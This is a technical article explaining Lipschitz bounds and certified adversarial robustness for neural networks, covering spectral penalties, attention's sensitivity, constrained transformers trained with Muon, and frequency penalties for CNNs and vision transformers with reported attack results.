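With a margin of 3, the two-layer example has a certified radius of 0.24 if the defender uses the bound of 9, and 1.41 if the defender uses the true constant. Both guarantees are valid, but the first radius is only about one sixth of the second. The same argument works for an L∞ attack if the constant is measured in the L∞ norm and the factor $\sqrt2$ is replaced by 2.

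Rescaling the logits changes $m$ and $K$ by the same factor, so reducing the Lipschitz constant improves a certificate only if the constant falls by a larger factor than the margins do. Luo and colleagues describe Lipschitz-margin training, a 2018 method that accounts for both the constant and the margins in the loss. It adds $\sqrt2\,cK$ to every wrong logit during training, so the correct logit has to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of $c$.

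### Why weight decay controls the bound only loosely

The L2 penalty on a matrix is proportional to the sum of its squared singular values, while the Lipschitz bound depends only on the largest singular value. For example, a 256-by-256 matrix whose singular values are all 1 has the same L2 penalty as one with a single singular value of 16 and the rest zero, because $256\times1^2=16^2$. But the second matrix can magnify a change 16 times as much. Across three such layers, the bound would be 1 for the first kind of matrix and 4,096 for the second.

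Weight decay lowers the bound in a plain network because it shrinks every singular value by the same proportion. But most of this shrinkage is in values that do not affect the bound, and gradient updates can increase the large ones again. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, even this effect disappears, because the layer's normalised output does not depend on the scale of its weights.

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato proposed penalising the largest singular value of each weight matrix directly, by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\sigma_1(W_\ell)^2$ to the loss. They estimate $\sigma_1$ by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $W$ and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that $W$ stretches most. Spectral normalisation uses the same estimate to set a hard limit, dividing the matrix by $\sigma_1$ so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1. Parseval networks are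 trained with a penalty on the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, which pushes every singular value toward 1.

If no layer can magnify a signal and ReLU removes part of it each time, the signal fades with depth. *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) analysed two types of layer with a Lipschitz constant guaranteed to be at most 1. For layers of equal width without biases, the paper's upper bound implies that the variance of the signal at least halves at each layer, so after 20 layers the output of an untrained network is about a thousand times smaller than its input. Starting with larger weights does not help, because the layers normalise the weights. The GroupSort activation avoids part of this loss by sorting values within small groups instead of deleting the negative ones, so the vector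 keeps its length.

### A convolution has a computable norm

A convolution is a linear map, so all of this applies to it. Its norm differs from that of the small filter grid because the filter acts on a whole image, and overlapping positions can reinforce one another. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns, makes the calculation manageable by turning the convolution into a separate small matrix for each pattern. The largest singular value among these matrices is the layer's Lipschitz constant (exactly, if the image wraps around at its edges).

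Three 3-by-3 filters show how little the size of the weights reveals:

| Filter | Sum of squared weights | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 in the centre, zeros elsewhere | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 1/9 everywhere | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1/9 with signs alternating like a checkerboard | 1/9 | 1 |

Weight decay penalises all three filters equally. The second, a smoothing filter, leaves a uniform image unchanged, and the third, a checkerboard filter, leaves a fine checkerboard unchanged except possibly for its sign, so both have a Lipschitz constant three times that of the first. A spectral penalty distinguishes the first filter from the other two, but it treats those two alike, although they respond to very different perturbations.

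### Attention has no global bound

Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in 2021, as Luo and colleagues report, and a small example shows the reason. Let each patch be a single number and set all the attention weights to 1. The patches are $t$, $R$ and $-R$. The first patch's output is then

$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+R\,e^{tR}-R\,e^{-tR}}{e^{t^2}+e^{tR}+e^{-tR}}.$$

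At $t=0$ the patch divides its attention equally and the output is zero. A slight change in $t$ shifts the attention toward $R$ or $-R$, and the slope of the output at $t=0$ is $(1+2R^2)/3$. This slope is 1 for $R=1$, 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$, and it keeps growing with $R$, so no single constant bounds it for every $R$.

A vision transformer does not face this problem in full, because pixels have a limited range and layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter attention. But layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of a patch's vector, so its slope can be very steep when that vector is nearly constant. Implementations limit the slope by adding a small constant to the variance, but with a constant of $10^{-6}$ the slope can still reach about 1,000 in each normalisation.

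Bounds for attention with limited inputs have improved. Luo and colleagues quote a 2024 bound whose constant grows with $n(n+1)$ for $n$ patches, which is 38,612 for the usual 196 patches. Another bound from the same year grows only with about $\sqrt n$. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derived bounds that do not depend on the number of patches or words. They wanted to track rounding errors, which spread through a network in much the same way as an attacker's small changes.

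The alternative is to change the attention. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of query and key with the squared distance between them, so a patch gives little weight to patches whose keys are far from its query. With this change, the slope at $t=0$ in the example above never exceeds about 1.65, however large $R$ becomes. The general bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs, though it still grows with their number. LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, rescales queries and keys to a fixed length, replaces layer normalisation with a version that only subtracts the mean, and gives each residual block a small learned weight.

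JaSMin, from 2025, keeps standard attention and penalises the Jacobian of its softmax. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest shares of a patch's attention, the penalty in its simplest form is the logarithm of

$$p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big),$$

taken for the most sensitive patch in each attention head. The expression is 0.5 for an even split between two patches, 0.005 for an even split among 196, and 0 when one patch gets everything. The penalty therefore discourages undecided attention between a few candidates and permits attention that is either very sharp or very even. Weight decay on the query and key weights can only push toward the even kind.

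### Weight decay under AdamW and Muon

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, found that the optimiser determines how well weight decay limits a layer's norm. They compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each update so that its singular values are all close to 1 and then multiplies it by the learning rate. A Muon update can therefore raise the spectral norm by at most $\eta$. Decay removes $\eta\lambda$ times the norm in the same step, so growth has to stop when

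$$\sigma_1(W)\,(1-\eta\lambda)+\eta=\sigma_1(W),\qquad\text{that is, at}\qquad \sigma_1(W)=\frac1\lambda .$$

With a decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, a layer whose norm starts below 10 cannot exceed 10. AdamW does not guarantee this $1/\lambda$ limit because it changes each weight by roughly $\eta$, and in a 256-by-256 matrix those changes can combine into an update with a spectral norm of $256\eta$ when their signs line up. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that this difference explains their results, but they did not test it separately.

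They trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser, the type of constraint, its strength and the learning rate. Both weight decay and spectral normalisation gave a lower loss at a given Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW.

They also designed a constraint for Muon. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix when only one singular value is too large, which weakens harmless directions too. Their spectral soft cap applies two polynomials in succession to all the singular values at once:

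$$p_1(s)=s-\alpha s^3,\qquad p_2(s)=s+\alpha s^3 .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the soft cap reduces a singular value of 0.5 to 0.499, a value of 1 to 0.97, and a value of 2 to 1.37, whereas weight decay would shrink all three by the same percentage. The method chooses $\alpha$ at each step to just offset the largest growth a Muon update could cause. On CIFAR-10, the soft cap, a sharper version of it and spectral normalisation came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay, with a smaller bound on the network's sensitivity. Stiefel projection, which pushes all singular values toward 1, and the other methods came within four points.

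For AdamW, the only competitive method was the spectral hammer, which finds the largest singular value at each step and resets it to the limit. It does not guarantee that every singular value stays within the limit, because several others can grow past it in the same step.

### The one adversarial test

Newhouse and colleagues ran one adversarial experiment, on two three-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. The first was trained with Muon and the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the second was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly. On 2,000 test images, the first network's accuracy fell more slowly as the attack's L2 limit grew.

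Newhouse and colleagues' bounds use the root-mean-square size of a vector, not its L2 length. For a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the conversion factor is $\sqrt{10/3072}$, or 0.057, so the L2 bounds are about 0.87 for the constrained network and 435 for the other. If pixels run from 0 to 1, certifying an L2 radius of 0.5 on an image would require a margin of 0.61 for the constrained network and 307 for the other. Only the first margin is plausible. Newhouse and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, though it might have been worth computing for the constrained network.

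The test is limited evidence about weight constraints. The two networks differed in optimiser and learning rate as well as constraint, so we don't know how the soft cap compares with ordinary weight decay under the same optimiser. Both networks were also less accurate on clean images than the best adversarially trained networks are under attack. The test included no transformers, so the paper provides no evidence that its constraints help transformers resist attacks.

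### Transformers with an enforced bound

To give their transformers a finite bound, Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and changed the other components. They divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. With this scaling, the constant of the attention operation is at most

$$\max\big(1,\;\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big),$$

where each norm is the root-mean-square size of the largest query, key or value vector. It is 1 if no vector is larger than 1, and 100 if they can reach 10. They also replaced the usual residual connection with a weighted average, which for $N$ residual connections is

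$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x).$$

If the block's constant is 1, so is the constant of the average, and the bound no longer doubles with every block.

A small transformer trained this way, with about two million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2, correctly predicted the next character in held-out passages of Shakespeare 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline trained for more steps with AdamW, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. Their best loss was 1.20, at a bound of about 6.

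The trade-off was much worse for a larger model with 145 million weights, trained on internet text. The limit in the table is the largest norm allowed for each weight matrix, rescaled for its shape.

| Model | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
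| Sharper cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline's accuracy after training on four times as much text. With a bound of $10^{264}$, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than $10^{-263}$, which is too small to be a useful guarantee.

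The formula for the residual connections shows where such numbers come from. An MLP block has two weight matrices and an activation function that Newhouse and colleagues divide by 1.1289. With 24 residual connections, one MLP block multiplies the bound by at most

$$\frac{23}{24}+\frac{1}{24}\cdot\frac{16\times16}{1.1289}\approx10.4$$

if the limit is 16, and by 0.995 if the limit is 1. A dozen MLP blocks at the higher limit contribute a factor of about $10^{12}$. Attention contributes most of the rest, because its constant depends on the product of two vector sizes, and the bound on those sizes also grows from layer to layer.

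The true constant is probably far smaller. The largest activation in the last model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so ordinary text does not push the network anywhere near the worst case. This helps keep training stable, and the constrained models trained without layer normalisation while an unconstrained version diverged. It does not help with certification, because an attacker looks for unusual inputs.

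Even the bound of 10 is too loose to guarantee a prediction on text. It covers changes to the token vectors, which have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Replacing one token can therefore move its vector by up to 2, and the bound then allows the logits to change by up to 20 in root-mean-square size. An image transformer would be a better test, because the usual threat models allow only small changes to its input.

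### Certification in 2026

Tighter bounds exist, but they take far more computation. Of the certified bounds that Luo and colleagues review, the product of layer norms takes the least computation and is usually the loosest. SeqLip refines it by measuring how closely the direction that one layer stretches most aligns with the direction that the next layer stretches most. The product leaves out this alignment, as in the two-layer example. LipSDP replaces the activation functions with constraints that an optimisation program can handle. LipMIP finds the exact constant for a ReLU network within a chosen region, but only for small networks. CLEVER estimates the local constant from sampled gradients and scales well, but the samples can miss the steepest point, so the estimate is not a certified bound.

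Luo and colleagues conclude that three problems remain open: tightening bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant without making them too slow to compute, constraining networks without weakening them, and extending certificates to other threat models and to large architectures such as transformers. Randomised smoothing avoids the first problem because it needs no such bound.

Certificates for text need a different distance measure. LipsLev (2024) measures distance by the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. It trains convolutional text classifiers whose margins change by at most 1 per edit. Using convolutions avoids the problem with attention.

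### A frequency penalty for convolutional filters

Some penalties limit sensitivity to one kind of change without providing a guarantee. *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) starts from an observation about EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. Adversarial training made the filters in its first layers respond mainly to broad patterns, but ordinary training did not.

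Their penalty imitates this without using adversarial examples. It writes each filter as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, which for a 3-by-3 filter range from a uniform square to a fine checkerboard. It penalises the weights of the finest patterns and adds a further term if the next-coarsest patterns outweigh the uniform one. By default, it applies only to the first third of the layers.

Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty changes a filter's direction, so batch normalisation does not cancel it. Lukasik and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ limit of 1/255, an eighth of the standard limit, and averaged the scores over five runs.

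| Network | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.3% to 89.9% | 30.9% to 41.8% | 10.8% to 26.8% |
| ResNet-9 | 94.3% to 93.2% | 53.0% to 56.1% | 37.5% to 43.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.4% to 89.0% | 54.1% to 59.6% | 45.5% to 53.3% |

The least robust network gained the most. In every row, the gain is larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. If the penalty had only masked the gradients, the gain should have been smaller under AutoAttack, which is the stronger test, so these improvements look real.

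The penalty helped much less on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 2.3% to 4.4%. A small ConvNeXt's rose only from 3.9% to 4.2%, and its clean accuracy fell by two points. Lukasik and colleagues say AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of such networks to 0% even at this perturbation limit. They suggest that ConvNeXt's larger 7-by-7 filters may need different settings.

In adversarial training at the usual perturbation limits, the penalty's gains were about as large as those a better weight decay coefficient can give. With FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 34.0% to 36.6%, but lowered ResNet-20's from 36.1% to 35.6%. In a single run on ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained and tested at 4/255 from 22.3% to 24.3%. A ResNet-9 appeared to gain 40 points, but only because the unpenalised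 network scored 0% under AutoAttack. The same unpenalised network scored 52.8% under 40-step PGD, and a gap that large points to severe gradient masking or a faulty evaluation, so the 40 points are not a fair measure of the penalty.

### A frequency penalty for vision transformers

The equivalent for transformers acts on the patch vectors, because a ViT has no small filters after its first layer. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) tracked how much neighbouring patch vectors differed as they passed through the network. In three ViTs trained on labelled images, the MLP layers in the middle blocks added fine variation that did not follow the outlines of objects. Attention mostly reduced fine variation or left it unchanged.

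Their method fine-tunes only the MLP layers and the final classifier. One term penalises any rise in average spatial frequency from one block to the next, a second preserves the orientation of the patterns, and a third keeps the output probabilities close to the original network's. Fine-tuning takes about 1,300 steps of 64 images each, or roughly 6% of one pass through ImageNet.

They attacked the networks with AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD at L∞ limits from 0.1/255 to 1/255.

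| Network | Clean | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.8% to 83.4% | 17.8% to 41.5% | 4.1% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| DeiT, distilled | 83.4% to 83.3% | 41.0% to 50.8% | 18.9% to 27.3% | 1.9% to 3.7% |
| FlexiViT | 84.4% to 84.1% | 29.2% to 38.7% | 7.8% to 14.3% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

A gain of almost 24 points is large for so little training, but it occurs with perturbations of less than a third of one brightness level, which rounding would erase. With perturbations of one full level, all three networks have accuracy below 4%.

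Wróbel and colleagues did not run the rest of AutoAttack, so part of the gain could come from gradients that mislead this one attack. Inflated logits are an unlikely cause, since the fine-tuned networks had to reproduce the original probabilities on clean images. The results suggest that some of a ViT's sensitivity to very small changes comes from its MLP layers, because the attention weights stayed frozen.
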